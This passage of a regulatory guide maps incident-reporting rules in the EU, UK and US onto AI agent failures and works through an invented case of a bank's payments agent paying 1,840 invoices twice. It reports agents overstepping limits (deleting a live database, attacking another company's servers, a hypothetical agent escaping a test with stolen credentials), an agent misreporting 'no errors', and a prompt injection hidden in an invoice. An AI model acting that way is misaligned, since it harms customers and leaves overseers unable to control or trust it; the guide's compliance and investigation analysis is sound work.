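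| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 (US public companies) | The company, to investors | A material cybersecurity incident | Four business days from finding it material | None; free text |
| Regulation SCI (US markets) | Exchanges, clearing agencies and some trading systems | Disruption, intrusion or a system that breaks the rules | Immediately; in writing within 24 hours | None; free text |
| UK operational-incident rules | Regulated financial firms, from March 18, 2027 | An operational incident that meets the regulators' thresholds | As soon as practicable, as proposed in 2024 | None in the regulators' published summaries |
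| NIS2 (EU infrastructure) | Essential and important entities | Severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month | General root-cause field |
| CIRCIA (US infrastructure) | Covered organisations, once the rule takes effect | A substantial cyber incident, as proposed | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransom payments | Form not settled |
| NERC CIP-008 (North American grid) | Grid companies | A malicious or suspicious event affecting certain control systems | One hour, or the end of the next day for an attempt | Attack vector only |
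| NERC EOP-004 (North American grid) | Grid companies | Specified effects on the grid | 24 hours or the end of the next business day | None; free text |
| Form DOE-417 (US electricity) | Electric utilities and grid operators | Specified disturbances and cyber events | From one hour, depending on the event | General cause boxes |

### DORA

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to firms including banks, insurers, trading venues and authorised crypto-asset service providers. It also covers IT suppliers but does not count them as "financial entities", and only financial entities have a duty to report. A bank therefore has to report a failure by an agent it bought, but the agent's vendor does not.

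DORA defines an ICT-related incident (one involving information and communication technology) as an event, unplanned by the firm, that compromises the security of its systems and harms its data or services. An agent's mistake fits this definition because the firm did not plan it, even though the agent may have chosen the action. The definition does not require an attacker, because DORA takes the term "security" from NIS2, where it means a system's ability to resist any event that could compromise data or services. For payment firms and banks, DORA also covers incidents that harm payment services "whether ICT-related or not".

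#### When an incident is major

Firms have to report only "major" incidents. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (European Commission, 2024) sets a two-part test for these. The first part is that the incident affected a critical service. An incident meets this part if it affected systems that support a critical or important function, affected a financial service that needs authorisation or supervision, or involved successful, malicious and unauthorised access to the firm's systems.

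The incident must then meet one of two conditions. A successful, malicious and unauthorised access that may result in data losses is enough alone. Otherwise the incident has to meet at least two of these thresholds:

| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000 of them; more than 30% of financial counterparts; more than 10% of the daily average number or value of transactions; or any client or counterpart the firm has identified as especially relevant |
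| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints from different clients, a likely failure to meet regulatory requirements, or a likely loss of clients that materially affects the business |
| Duration | More than 24 hours until resolution, or more than 2 hours of downtime in services supporting a critical function |
| Geography | An impact in two or more member states |
| Data | Harm to data that affects the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
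| Cost | More than €100,000, before any recovery |

An agent's mistake can meet two of these thresholds quickly. If an agent deleted a payment firm's live database, as happened at PocketOS, three hours of downtime would meet the duration threshold, and the missing payment records would probably meet the data threshold. Restoring everything three days later would not change this, because the European Commission counts data that is "temporarily or permanently" inaccessible. Under the AI Act's draft guidance, by contrast, recovery weighs against calling a data loss serious.

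Press attention also counts towards the total. News outlets often cover agent failures that they would ignore if a person had caused them, so an agent incident could meet the reputation threshold more easily than a similar human error. The firm still has to consider how visible the incident became, and a passing mention in a trade newsletter is weaker evidence than national coverage.

Lost assets, including cryptocurrency, count towards the cost threshold only if the financial firm is liable for them. If an authorised EU firm ran a service like Bankrbot, the theft of tokens worth at least $155,000 would exceed €100,000 before recoveries, even though the attacker returned 80% of the funds. But if the firm held no keys and owed the customer nothing, the stolen tokens might not count as its loss. The firm would then have to check the other thresholds, such as the number of customers affected.

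Two or more smaller incidents within six months count as one major incident if they have the same apparent root cause and together meet the test. Most firms have to check for such patterns every month. A firm that files one deletion by an agent under "human error" and the next under "software configuration" could miss the pattern, even if the same overly broad access token caused both.

#### The three reports

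The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) requires a firm to submit the first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. If a bank becomes aware of a deletion at 9 a.m. on Tuesday and classifies it as major at noon, the notification is due by 4 p.m. that day. If the bank doesn't classify it as major until 8 a.m. on Wednesday, the notification is due by 9 a.m., when the 24 hours end.

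If the bank does not classify the incident until 11 a.m. on Wednesday, when the 24 hours have already passed, it has until 3 p.m. to submit the notification. This exception is reasonable for an incident that gets worse over time, but it gives a bank that investigates slowly more time than one that investigates quickly. A supervisor can compare the times of detection and classification, which both appear in the notification.

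The first notification must describe the incident and list the criteria that made it major. The firm has to give the incident's origin only if known, so it can file before establishing that an agent was responsible. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the notification, even if nothing has changed. The final report, which includes the root cause, is due within a month of the latest intermediate report.

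Some smaller firms can wait until noon on the next working day to report if a deadline falls on a weekend or bank holiday. Banks, central counterparties and trading venues do not get this extension for the first two reports. A bank that runs an agent unattended at weekends therefore needs someone on duty who can classify an incident.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302* (2025), a supplier or other third party that handles reporting for several firms can submit one combined report about a failure at an IT provider. All the firms must have classified the incident as major and have the same supervisor, one that allows combined reports. This could help if a faulty update to one agent product disrupted dozens of small insurers, but the largest banks, trading venues and central counterparties still have to report individually.

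#### Near misses under DORA

A firm may voluntarily notify its supervisor of a "significant cyber threat", meaning one that could have caused a major incident. An agent that almost deleted a payment database might qualify, but the criteria are designed for threats from attackers. The firm must consider the capabilities and intent of "threat actors", and the notification form includes a question about whether the threat is still active. A firm reporting an agent's near miss would have to explain that the threat was its own software and that the agent still had access.

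### US banks and public companies

The three federal banking regulators (the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) adopted the 36-hour rule in 2021. It defines a computer-security incident as an occurrence that actually harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or its data. The definition doesn't require an attacker, and the regulators' examples include a failed system upgrade that causes widespread outages.

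A bank has to notify its regulator when such an incident has materially disrupted, or is reasonably likely to materially disrupt, one of three things:

- its ability to serve a material portion of its customers
- a business line whose failure would cause a material loss of revenue, profit or value
- operations whose failure would threaten US financial stability

The bank has 36 hours from when it determines that this has happened, and it can give notice by email or telephone. The rule covers an agent that takes down a bank's mobile app for a day. It probably doesn't cover an agent that sends a large payment to the wrong company, because the bank loses money but its systems keep working.

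The rule also requires certain service providers to tell their affected bank customers as soon as possible if an incident has materially disrupted a covered service for four or more hours, or is likely to. A company whose agent runs part of a bank's operations may need to give this notice, while the bank decides whether to tell the regulator.

#### Form 8-K

Public companies in the United States have a separate duty to investors. Since December 2023, Item 1.05 of the SEC's Form 8-K has required them to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. They must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The disclosure must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business, but can leave out technical details that would hinder the company's response.

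The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" on or through a company's information systems that jeopardises those systems or the information in them. The SEC explained in its 2023 release adopting the rule that an accidental occurrence is also unauthorised, even without confirmed malicious activity. An agent's mistaken deletion can therefore qualify even if the agent used valid credentials.

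The materiality test excludes most known cases. Losing records on 1,206 executives would rarely matter to investors in a large company, but losing the records behind a quarter's sales might. Concluding that an agent's mistake was not a cybersecurity incident does not release a company from other disclosure duties, because a large loss may matter to investors whatever its cause.

#### Regulation SCI

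Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity) applies to exchanges, clearing agencies and certain large trading systems. Its triggers are a disruption or significant degradation of a covered system, an unauthorised entry, and a "systems compliance issue", in which a system operates in a way that breaks securities law or the organisation's own rules.

The compliance trigger covers agent failures that the other two triggers could miss. For example, an agent might change how an exchange ranks incoming orders without slowing the exchange or entering a system it isn't authorized to use. The event is still reportable if the new ranking breaks the exchange's published rules.

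The organisation must notify the SEC immediately once responsible staff have a reasonable basis to conclude that an event occurred, then file a written notice within 24 hours. Events with little or no effect have lighter requirements, such as quarterly summaries of minor disruptions and intrusions. Form SCI has fields for the type of event and a description, but none for an AI cause.

Most brokers fall outside this regulation. The SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers in 2023 but withdrew the proposal in June 2025. So a trading firm like Knight Capital would generally have no duty under the regulation if an agent caused a similar failure today, although the exchanges it traded on might.

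### The UK's rules from 2027

The UK's financial regulators are replacing several reporting schemes with one regime, which starts on March 18, 2027. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Bank of England are all taking part (FCA, *PS26/2*, 2026). According to a summary by the law firm CMS (*FCA*, 2026), firms will use a single definition and a single portal, and the regime will also cover payment service providers and registered credit rating agencies. The Bank of England issued its own policy statement for financial market infrastructures, such as clearing houses (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026).

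The FCA's December 2024 consultation proposed to define an operational incident as an event that disrupts a firm's operations and either interrupts a service to someone outside the firm or affects the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of an outsider's data. Under that definition, an agent that deletes customer accounts causes an operational incident regardless of its credentials. An agent that quietly copies customer data is harder to classify, because it may not disrupt the firm's operations.

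A firm should check these points against the final rules. A&O Shearman's *UK regulators final policy on operational incident and third-party reporting* says the rules contain a definition, reporting thresholds and two kinds of report. *FCA Policy Statement on operational incident and third party reporting* explains that about 90% of the firms that only the FCA regulates will use the "standard" report, and the rest will use the "enhanced" one.

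The regime also requires firms to report their material arrangements with third parties and keep a register of them. The FCA says many reported incidents start at third parties. If a bank depends on an outside company's AI agent for an important service, the regulator could use the register to find other firms with the same supplier. When one bank reports an incident, the regulator could then question the others before the same fault affects them.

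Until March 2027, the existing rules apply, including the FCA's general principle that a firm must disclose anything the regulator would reasonably expect to know. Firms would therefore still have to report a serious agent failure that happened in January 2027.

### NIS2 and other EU cybersecurity rules

NIS2 is the EU's cybersecurity directive for sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. Financial firms report under DORA instead. NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises data or services, whether or not an attacker caused it. An incident is "significant" if it has caused, or could cause, severe operational disruption or financial loss for the organisation, or considerable damage to others.

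NIS2 is broader than the AI Act because it covers what an incident could cause, while the AI Act requires an actual consequence. Suppose a hospital's agent corrupts its booking system, and staff switch to paper before any patient misses treatment. The event might still be reportable under NIS2 because of the disruption it could have caused. If nothing was compromised, the event is a near miss, which NIS2 lets organisations report voluntarily.

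The organisation sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident. According to Orbiq, a compliance software company, it then sends a notification within 72 hours of becoming aware and a final report within a month of that notification. The final report must give the type of threat or root cause that probably triggered the incident.

#### Thresholds for digital services

Member states apply the general definition to most sectors, so practice can vary. For cloud providers, data centres, online marketplaces and some other digital services, the Commission set common thresholds in Implementing Regulation 2024/2690. An incident is significant if, among other things, it:

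- causes or could cause a direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower
- kills someone or considerably damages their health
- involves a successful, suspectedly malicious and unauthorised access that could cause severe operational disruption

Each type of service has further thresholds. A cloud provider has to report if a service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. It also has to report if availability is limited for more than an hour for over 5% of the service's users in the EU or over 1 million of them, whichever is smaller. Scheduled maintenance doesn't count.

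These limits would close much of the gap that the AI Act leaves for cloud outages. A 13-hour failure of a major European cloud service would far exceed the 30-minute limit, even if engineers could reverse it. The limits might not cover a failure like the one that press reports linked to Kiro, because a tool for viewing costs may not count as a cloud service of its own. NIS2 did not apply to that outage because it was in mainland China.

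A planned maintenance window would not excuse an outage caused by an agent that went beyond the plan. If the provider scheduled a one-hour update and the agent deleted the environment instead, the outage would not be a planned consequence of the maintenance.

#### Personal data

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies alongside these rules when an incident involves personal data. Its definition of a breach includes "accidental" destruction, loss or alteration. An agent that uses valid credentials to delete customer accounts can therefore cause a reportable breach even if no outsider sees the data. The organisation must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Restoring the data quickly from backup lowers that risk, but the organisation must still assess it.

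#### Makers of agents

Since September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has also required companies that make software or hardware to report severe incidents that affect a product's security. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2026), explains the fields on the reporting form for the 24-hour early warning, the 72-hour notification and the final report.

This rule could cover an event like the altered release of Amazon Q. The Act counts an incident as severe if it has led, or could lead, to malicious code in a product or a user's systems, even if no customer lost anything. The attacker's instructions to the AI model were in ordinary language, so a manufacturer could dispute whether they were "code". But the attacker had also changed the product's source files, so reporting the incident would be the safer choice.

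#### One form and possibly one portal

Reporting the same event under several of these laws is becoming somewhat easier. On May 26, the European Commission's *NIS2 Cooperation Group adopts common templates for incident reporting* (2026) announced a uniform format for NIS2 reports. The law firm Ropes & Gray welcomes the consistent content but notes that organisations still face separate notifications, national portals and procedures.

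The Commission has also proposed a single EU portal that would accept reports under NIS2, the GDPR and DORA, according to Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package*. The plan is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, and Alston & Bird still described it as a proposal in March 2026. The portal would save work but wouldn't change who must report under NIS2, because the proposal keeps that law's triggers and deadlines, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. A hospital would still have to decide whether an agent's mistake was significant before reporting it through the portal.

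### CIRCIA and the electricity sector

The United States does not yet have a general reporting duty in force for critical infrastructure. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but most of its requirements depend on a rule from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. CISA missed an October 2025 deadline to finish the rule. According to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), the final version went to the White House on October 1, 2026, and was still pending on November 10.

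Once CISA's incident-reporting rule takes effect, covered organisations will have 72 hours to report an incident after they reasonably believe it occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The rule's scope could differ from the April 2024 proposal because many commenters asked for a narrower rule. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

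Under the proposal, an event must be both a "cyber incident" and "substantial", and an agent's mistake may meet only the second test. A substantial incident includes one that disrupts an organisation's ability to do business or deliver services, which could describe a deletion. A cyber incident must jeopardise a system or its information "without lawful authority". A power company's own agent, using credentials the company gave it, arguably acted with lawful authority even if it did something nobody wanted. If the final rule keeps this wording, CISA could add an example to clarify whether such mistakes count.

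#### Grid reports

Electricity companies already have their own reporting duties. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, has one standard for cyber incidents and another for physical effects on the grid, and the two apply very differently to AI agents.

The cyber standard, CIP-008, defines an incident as "a malicious act or suspicious event" that compromises or disrupts certain control systems or their protections, or attempts to do so. The company must report an incident within one hour of determining that it is reportable, and a reportable attempt by the end of the next calendar day. Reports go to the industry's information-sharing centre and, in the United States, to CISA. They must give the effect, the attack vector and the level of intrusion.

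If an operator's own agent shuts down a control server by mistake, the shutdown has no malicious purpose. It might still look suspicious until staff find the agent's command, so the operator should treat it as potentially reportable while it remains unexplained. Once staff confirm from the logs that it was an ordinary mistake, CIP-008 may no longer apply.

The event standard, EOP-004, covers the mistake if its effects are large enough. One trigger is a complete loss of monitoring or control at a staffed grid control centre for 30 continuous minutes, whether an attacker, an engineer or an agent caused it. The company must report such an event within 24 hours of recognising it, or by the end of the next business day.

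The Department of Energy collects its own reports on Form DOE-417. Reports of the most urgent events, including the uncontrolled loss of 300 megawatts of firm load for 15 minutes or more, are due within one hour. Other reports have deadlines of six hours or longer. The form's cause boxes include cyber events, equipment failure and operator action. A failure involving an agent could plausibly fit any of these, so two utilities might classify the same failure differently. The written description is a better place to identify the agent.

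No known incident has tested these readings, but they matter because a utility would have little time to interpret the rules during an incident. *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, warns that a single cyber incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition.

### Testing valid credentials against each definition

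"Unauthorised" can refer to an agent's permissions or its instructions. The PocketOS agent's token allowed the deletion, but the company's instructions did not, so lawyers could disagree about whether the deletion was authorised.

The table applies the definitions to three situations. In the first, a company's own agent uses valid credentials to delete live data, which interrupts a service. In the second, the company's agent uses valid credentials to copy confidential data, but every service keeps running and no attacker is involved. In the third, an outside agent uses stolen credentials to read data without causing an outage. The answers are interpretations of the texts, since no regulator has ruled on these situations.

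| Rule and deciding words | Own agent deletes data | Own agent copies data | Outside agent uses stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA: "malicious and unauthorised access", or two other thresholds | Yes, with two thresholds | Only with two thresholds | Probably, if data losses may follow |
| 36-hour rule: materially disrupted or degraded | Yes, if banking suffers materially | Probably not | Only if material disruption is likely |
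| Form 8-K: "unauthorized occurrence" | Yes, if material | Probably, if material | Yes, if material |
| Regulation SCI: disruption, or "unauthorized entry" | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| NIS2: severe disruption, financial loss or damage to others | Yes, if severe | Yes, if the damage is considerable | Yes, if it could cause either |
| CIRCIA proposal: "without lawful authority" | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes, if substantial |
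| NERC CIP-008: "malicious act or suspicious event" | Only while suspicious | Only while suspicious | Yes, if it reaches covered systems |
| NERC EOP-004: effect on the grid | Yes, if large enough | No | No |

The second column suggests that disruption rules mostly cover an agent's mistakes. The exceptions are CIRCIA's proposal and CIP-008, which can cover a disruption only if it also meets a test about authority, malice or suspicion. The gap is larger in the third column, because an agent can expose confidential data without interrupting anything, and a rule designed for intruders may not cover exposure by the company's own software.

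DORA partly fills this gap. One of its tests for data loss is whether data reached "an unauthorised party or system". An agent is a system, so a bank whose agent read files outside its task could count the access as a loss of confidentiality. To be reportable, the incident would still have to meet a second threshold, such as more than 100,000 affected clients, because the only trigger that is sufficient by itself requires malice.

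Malice is also uncertain when someone else's agent breaks in. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face though OpenAI had not asked them to. A bank in the same position would have seen stolen credentials and an intruder moving between servers, without knowing who was responsible or why. NIS2's thresholds for digital services avoid this problem by using the phrase "suspectedly malicious". Under DORA, the bank should also file a report while an attack is the best explanation. It can correct the cause in a later report, and reclassify the incident if it never met the criteria for a major one.

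In a prompt injection, the agent uses valid credentials but follows an attacker's instructions. DORA's definition of a cyber-attack includes an attempt to make "unauthorised use" of an asset, which describes the attacker's use of the agent well. Regulation SCI's "unauthorized entry" fits less clearly, because the attacker may never have logged in to anything. The incident record should therefore describe the agent's credentials and the source of its instructions separately.

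In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who used his valid access to a licence-plate database for an improper purpose had not "exceeded authorized access" under the federal computer-crime law. A company could cite the case to argue that an agent with valid credentials acted with authority, although the case doesn't interpret any reporting rule. For Form 8-K, the SEC's treatment of accidents is a good answer to that argument, because the relevant definition concerns an unauthorised *occurrence* rather than unauthorised access.

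A misdirected payment can fall outside both kinds of rule. If an agent sends $400,000 to the wrong supplier through a working payment system, no service stops and nobody breaks in. If a bank covered by DORA bore the loss, the incident would meet the cost threshold, but the bank would have to report it only if it also met a second threshold and affected a critical service.

### Recording an AI cause on the form

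The DORA form shows how difficult agent incidents are to find in regulators' data. Its five broad root causes are malicious actions, process failure, system failure, human error and external event. None of the more detailed choices mentions AI, although a firm can select several and add a description.

For an agent that deletes a live database, a firm could use these entries:

| What happened | Entry on the DORA form |
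|---|---|
| The agent's access was too broad | Process failure: monitoring and control, then "identity and access management" |
| The agent chose the wrong database | System failure: "other", with an explanation |
| An employee approved the command without understanding it | Human error: "mistake" |
| The backup disappeared with the data | Process failure: ICT operations, then "backup and restore" |
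| A supplier's agent caused the failure | External event: "third-party failures" |

These entries describe the conditions well, but only "other" lets the firm describe the agent's choice. The firm should write "AI agent" there and in its account of events, so that a supervisor can find the report with a text search. If firms write "automation error" or name only the product, a count of AI incidents will be too low. The form separates gross losses from recoveries, which makes it more useful on cost than most public incident databases.

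CISA's voluntary form is limited in a different way, in that its labels can make a mistake look like an attack. Mascellino reports that on the November 2026 version, reporters indicate whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. The form describes activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. The PocketOS deletion would resemble the catalogue's entries for using valid accounts and destroying data, but those labels alone would not show that it was a mistake. "Insider threat" is the closest of the four types, and a reporter should explain that the insider was software.

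For now, only federal civilian agencies have a general duty to report incidents to CISA, although grid companies send it some reports under CIP-008. Other organisations can report voluntarily and may be able to protect what they submit from public disclosure. A company that is unsure whether an agent acted "without lawful authority" can therefore report the incident without conceding that it did.

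#### The common reporting format

A bank that operates in several countries may have to describe one incident on several incompatible forms. In April 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, published a common Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE). It standardises the information in reports on operational incidents, including cyber incidents. Authorities can adopt all of it, part of it or none, and they still set their own triggers and deadlines for reporting.

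FIRE would be a good place for a field on AI agents, because a shared definition would let supervisors compare reports across countries. The field could record whether an AI model chose the action that caused the harm, with "unknown" as an option. A yes-or-no question about AI involvement would be less useful, because it would group incidents in which an agent deleted a database with incidents in which a chatbot was merely running on the same server.

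#### What regulators have said about agents

Regulators' statements in 2025 and 2026 mostly concerned how firms supervise AI rather than how they report its failures. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, discussed AI agents in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025. It warned that agents might act without human approval, exceed the user's intended authority or take steps that are hard to audit. It suggested monitoring agents' access and recording their actions. Those records would help a firm classify an incident, but FINRA's report did not create a new duty to report one.

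The FSB's October 2025 report on monitoring AI in finance found that authorities were still at an early stage of this work and lacked data and common definitions. Existing incident reports could supply some of that data, but only if the forms consistently recorded whether AI was involved.

*UK*, the law firm HFW's summary of the new UK rules, places them in the context of rapid technological change, "including the use of AI". Mentioning AI as context is weaker than requiring firms to identify it in a report. The FCA has published guidance with examples of what firms should report and plans to review the regime two years after it starts. An example involving an agent with valid credentials would help firms before that review, because they have to decide whether an incident is reportable while still trying to stop it.

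## One incident taken from first alert to filed reports

The bank, the agent, the tests and all the figures in this case are invented, except where a sentence names a source. The events take place in March 2027, under the rules known in early December 2026.

An EU bank pays supplier invoices on behalf of its business customers. On Thursday, March 4, an employee tells the bank's payments agent to clear a backlog by noon. The agent reads a copy of the ledger last updated on Tuesday, so 1,840 invoices that the bank paid on Wednesday still appear unpaid. The agent pays them again, for a total of €2.3 million. At 9:10 a.m. a customer calls about a double charge. Staff halt the payment service from 9:30 a.m. to 12:30 p.m., and the bank refunds its customers the same day. By March 11 it has recovered €2.1 million from the suppliers.

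### Preserving the logs and verifying the event

Staff should stop the agent by withdrawing its permission to pay, because restarting or updating it could destroy evidence. They should copy the stale ledger first, because the next successful update will overwrite it, and nobody could then show what the agent had read.

Next they save the agent's instructions, tool outputs, written reasoning and actions. Ezell and colleagues also recommend recording the exact model and system version, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies. Investigators need these details to rerun the session. They also need the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it, in this case the payment queue and the account balances. The bank asks the model's vendor to preserve its logs.

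The agent's closing message reads "backlog cleared, no errors", so staff cannot use it to verify the event. They search the settled payments for pairs with the same invoice number, amount and recipient, and find 1,852. Of these, 12 are legitimate instalments, leaving 1,840 duplicates.

### Testing the agent's role

The failed ledger update was an ordinary software fault, so someone could reasonably call the whole event a software bug. To test this, the bank rebuilds the task offline and runs the agent 30 times with the stale ledger and 30 times with a current one. The agent pays invoices twice in 21 sessions with the stale ledger and in none with the current one, a difference of 70 percentage points. By Wang and colleagues' calculation, the true rate of double payment with a current ledger could still be as high as about 11%, because the bank ran only 30 sessions.

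Both halves of this comparison use the agent, so the bank also gives the stale ledger to the older payment program that the agent replaced. That program stops every time because it rejects any ledger more than 12 hours old. The agent received the same date in the ledger's header but usually paid anyway. The event is therefore an agent incident with a contributing software fault. If the older program had also paid everything twice, "software bug" would have been the better label.

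Two more tests help explain the agent's choice. Removing the noon deadline reduces the harmful sessions only from 21 to 17 of 30, which could be chance. Warning the agent that the ledger is two days old and that paying from it may duplicate payments reduces them to 3. The wording of such a warning matters. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions when a note included both the hazard and its consequence, but in 58% of sessions when it included only the hazard.

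### Recording the causes

| Condition | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could send €2.3 million without approval (primary cause: unchecked authority) | Permission settings and payment log | High |
| The ledger was two days old | Saved copy and the log of the failed update | High |
| The new payment process had no check on the ledger's age | Comparison with the older program | High |
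| The agent missed the significance of the ledger's date | Session log and the test with a warning | Medium |
| The deadline encouraged the agent to pay | Test without the deadline | Low |
| The model's training contributed | Would require the vendor's records | Unknown |

"Unchecked authority" fits better than "wrong target" as the primary cause, because the agent did roughly what it was asked but needed no approval for a major step. Each payment went to the right supplier for the right amount, but the bank no longer owed the money. A second coder could still argue that the agent chose the wrong set of invoices, so the record may need both labels.

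### Loss before and after recovery

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Refunds to customers | €2,300,000 |
| Overtime and outside help | €30,000 |
| Fees lost during the halt | €10,000 |
| **Loss before recovery** | **€2,340,000** |
| Recovered by March 11 | €2,100,000 |
| **Loss after recovery** | **€240,000** |

The table leaves out the cost of a new duplicate-payment check, because that is an improvement.

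### Applying DORA's criteria

The event counts as an incident under DORA because it interrupted a service. It also affected a critical service, because payment services require authorisation. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed in a published answer that meeting any one part of the critical-service test is enough. An industry association had warned that this reading could make almost every incident at a regulated firm major.

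| Criterion | Facts | Threshold met? |
|---|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | No customer could use the service during the halt; the limit is 10% of clients | Yes |
| Reputation | 60 customers complained about the same error; no press coverage | Probably |
| Duration | Three hours of downtime; the limit is two | Yes |
| Geography | All customers are in one country, though some suppliers are abroad | Probably not |
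| Data | An update failed, but nobody altered or lost data | Doubtful |
| Cost | €2.34 million before recovery; the limit is €100,000 | Yes |

Two thresholds would have been enough, so the incident is major.

The bank would meet the cost threshold even if suppliers returned every euro, because the European Commission's criteria do not deduct recovered money. Whether it met the threshold would be less certain if the bank had paid its own suppliers twice. The list of costs includes compensation to customers and stolen funds, but does not expressly mention a firm's own mistaken payments. The incident would still be major because of the clients affected and the downtime.

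The duplicates made up only 3% of a normal day's transactions. The halt brought the incident over the limits for clients and downtime, and the criteria make no exception for a halt that staff chose. The downtime could also exceed three hours. If payments delayed by the halt went out only at 3 p.m., the bank would have to count downtime from the start of the incident until then. Staff should still halt a service when that prevents further losses, because another batch of duplicates would cost far more than filing a report.

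### The reports on a timeline

| Time | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| Thursday, March 4, 9:10 a.m. | The customer's call makes the bank aware; the 24-hour clock starts |
| 1:00 p.m. | The bank classifies the incident as major; the four-hour clock starts |
| 4:30 p.m. | The bank files the initial notification, half an hour before the deadline |
| Sunday, March 7, 4:30 p.m. | The intermediate report is due |
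| Thursday, March 11 | The bank files an updated intermediate report that includes the €2.1 million |
| Monday, April 12, noon | The final report is due |

Under the European Commission's time limits, banks get a weekend extension only for the final report. It would otherwise be due on Sunday, April 11, a month after the updated intermediate report.

The payment service was running again before the first deadline, so the bank could have filed the first two reports together. Filing them separately gave it time to work out how many customers and transactions the incident affected.

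On the form, the bank selects "payment-related" and "system failure" as incident types. In the final report it names the AI agent under "system failure: other" and lists the missing approval as a process failure. The recovery doesn't justify withdrawing the report, because the European Commission's form lets a bank reclassify an incident as non-major only if the incident "at no time fulfilled" the criteria.

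A bank supervised by the European Central Bank (ECB) does not need to send the ECB a second copy of its DORA reports. National authorities forward them to the ECB, according to Vixio's *EBA Issues Last-Minute DORA Q&As*.

### Why the AI Act probably adds no report

Paying invoices is not a high-risk use under the AI Act, and the rules for the listed high-risk uses do not start until December 2027. Even for high-risk systems in financial services, the Commission's draft guidance would require an extra report only for incidents involving fundamental rights, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. Duplicate payments to the right suppliers don't involve fundamental rights, although discriminatory loan rejections by an agent could.

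The model's provider has a separate duty to report serious incidents, but this one probably doesn't qualify, because the bank refunded its customers and recovered most of the money. The bank should still tell the provider, whose other customers may use the model for payments.

### The public database entry

| Field | Draft entry for the invented case |
|---|---|
| Title | Bank's AI payments agent reportedly paid 1,840 invoices twice |
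| Date | March 4, 2027 |
| Description | An AI agent at an EU bank reportedly used an out-of-date ledger and paid 1,840 supplier invoices a second time, sending out €2.3 million. Staff halted the payment service for three hours. The bank refunded its customers and had recovered €2.1 million by March 11. |
| Deployer | The bank |
| Developer | Unknown |
| Harmed parties | The bank and its business customers |
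| Agent's role | The agent acted; semi-autonomous |
| Type of event | Safety failure without an attacker |
| Harm | Realised: financial loss and service outage |
| OWASP category | Tool misuse |

The last four labels follow Kumar and colleagues' definitions. "Semi-autonomous" fits because the agent made many payments without separate approval while doing a task an employee had given it. "Tool misuse" covers an agent that uses a legitimate tool unsafely while staying within its permissions. All 1,840 payments belong in one record because they came from one event.

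### Changing one fact at a time

#### An invoice tricked the agent

Suppose the ledger was current, but one invoice contained a hidden instruction to treat the whole batch as unpaid. The root cause becomes "untrusted instruction" and the OWASP category "goal hijack". Staff must also save the original invoice file. To test the cause, they replace the instruction with neutral text of the same length and rerun the agent.

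The incident is still major under DORA for the same reasons, so the bank doesn't have to decide whether hidden text amounts to "unauthorised access". But the incident type now includes "cybersecurity-related", so the bank must describe the attacker's techniques and may also have to supply technical traces, such as the address that sent the invoice. In the database, the event is now classed as an attack in real use.

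#### An employee caught the error before payment

Suppose an employee recognised one of Wednesday's invoices and cancelled the batch before any money left the bank. The loss is zero, but the record should also state that €2.3 million was at risk and that the last safeguard was one person's memory. Under the OECD's definition this is a hazard, while the AI Incident Database could list it as near harm because a person stopped it.

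If the service kept running, the bank does not have to report the incident under DORA. But if staff halted the service for three hours to investigate, the incident could still be major, and so reportable, even though the bank lost no money. The halt alone meets the thresholds for clients and downtime.

#### The agent came from a developer's test

Suppose an agent escaped from a frontier developer's test, used stolen credentials to enter the bank's systems and made the second payments. The bank would at first report an attack. The intrusion could make the incident major even without a halt or a financial loss.

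At this point, the bank has the network and payment logs, and the developer has the agent's instructions and reasoning. The bank's record should list the exposed credentials as a cause and mark the agent's reasons as unknown until the developer supplies its logs.

A developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice would probably have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The three US state laws probably require no report, because the loss is far below $1 billion and nobody was hurt. The developer would still need to check whether the incident falls under the laws' deception category. If nobody directed the agent to attack, the database entry should change from an attack to a safety failure.

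### Likely mistakes and how to spot them

| Mistake | How it shows up |
|---|---|
| Trusting the agent's summary | The record matches the agent's closing message but not the payment log |
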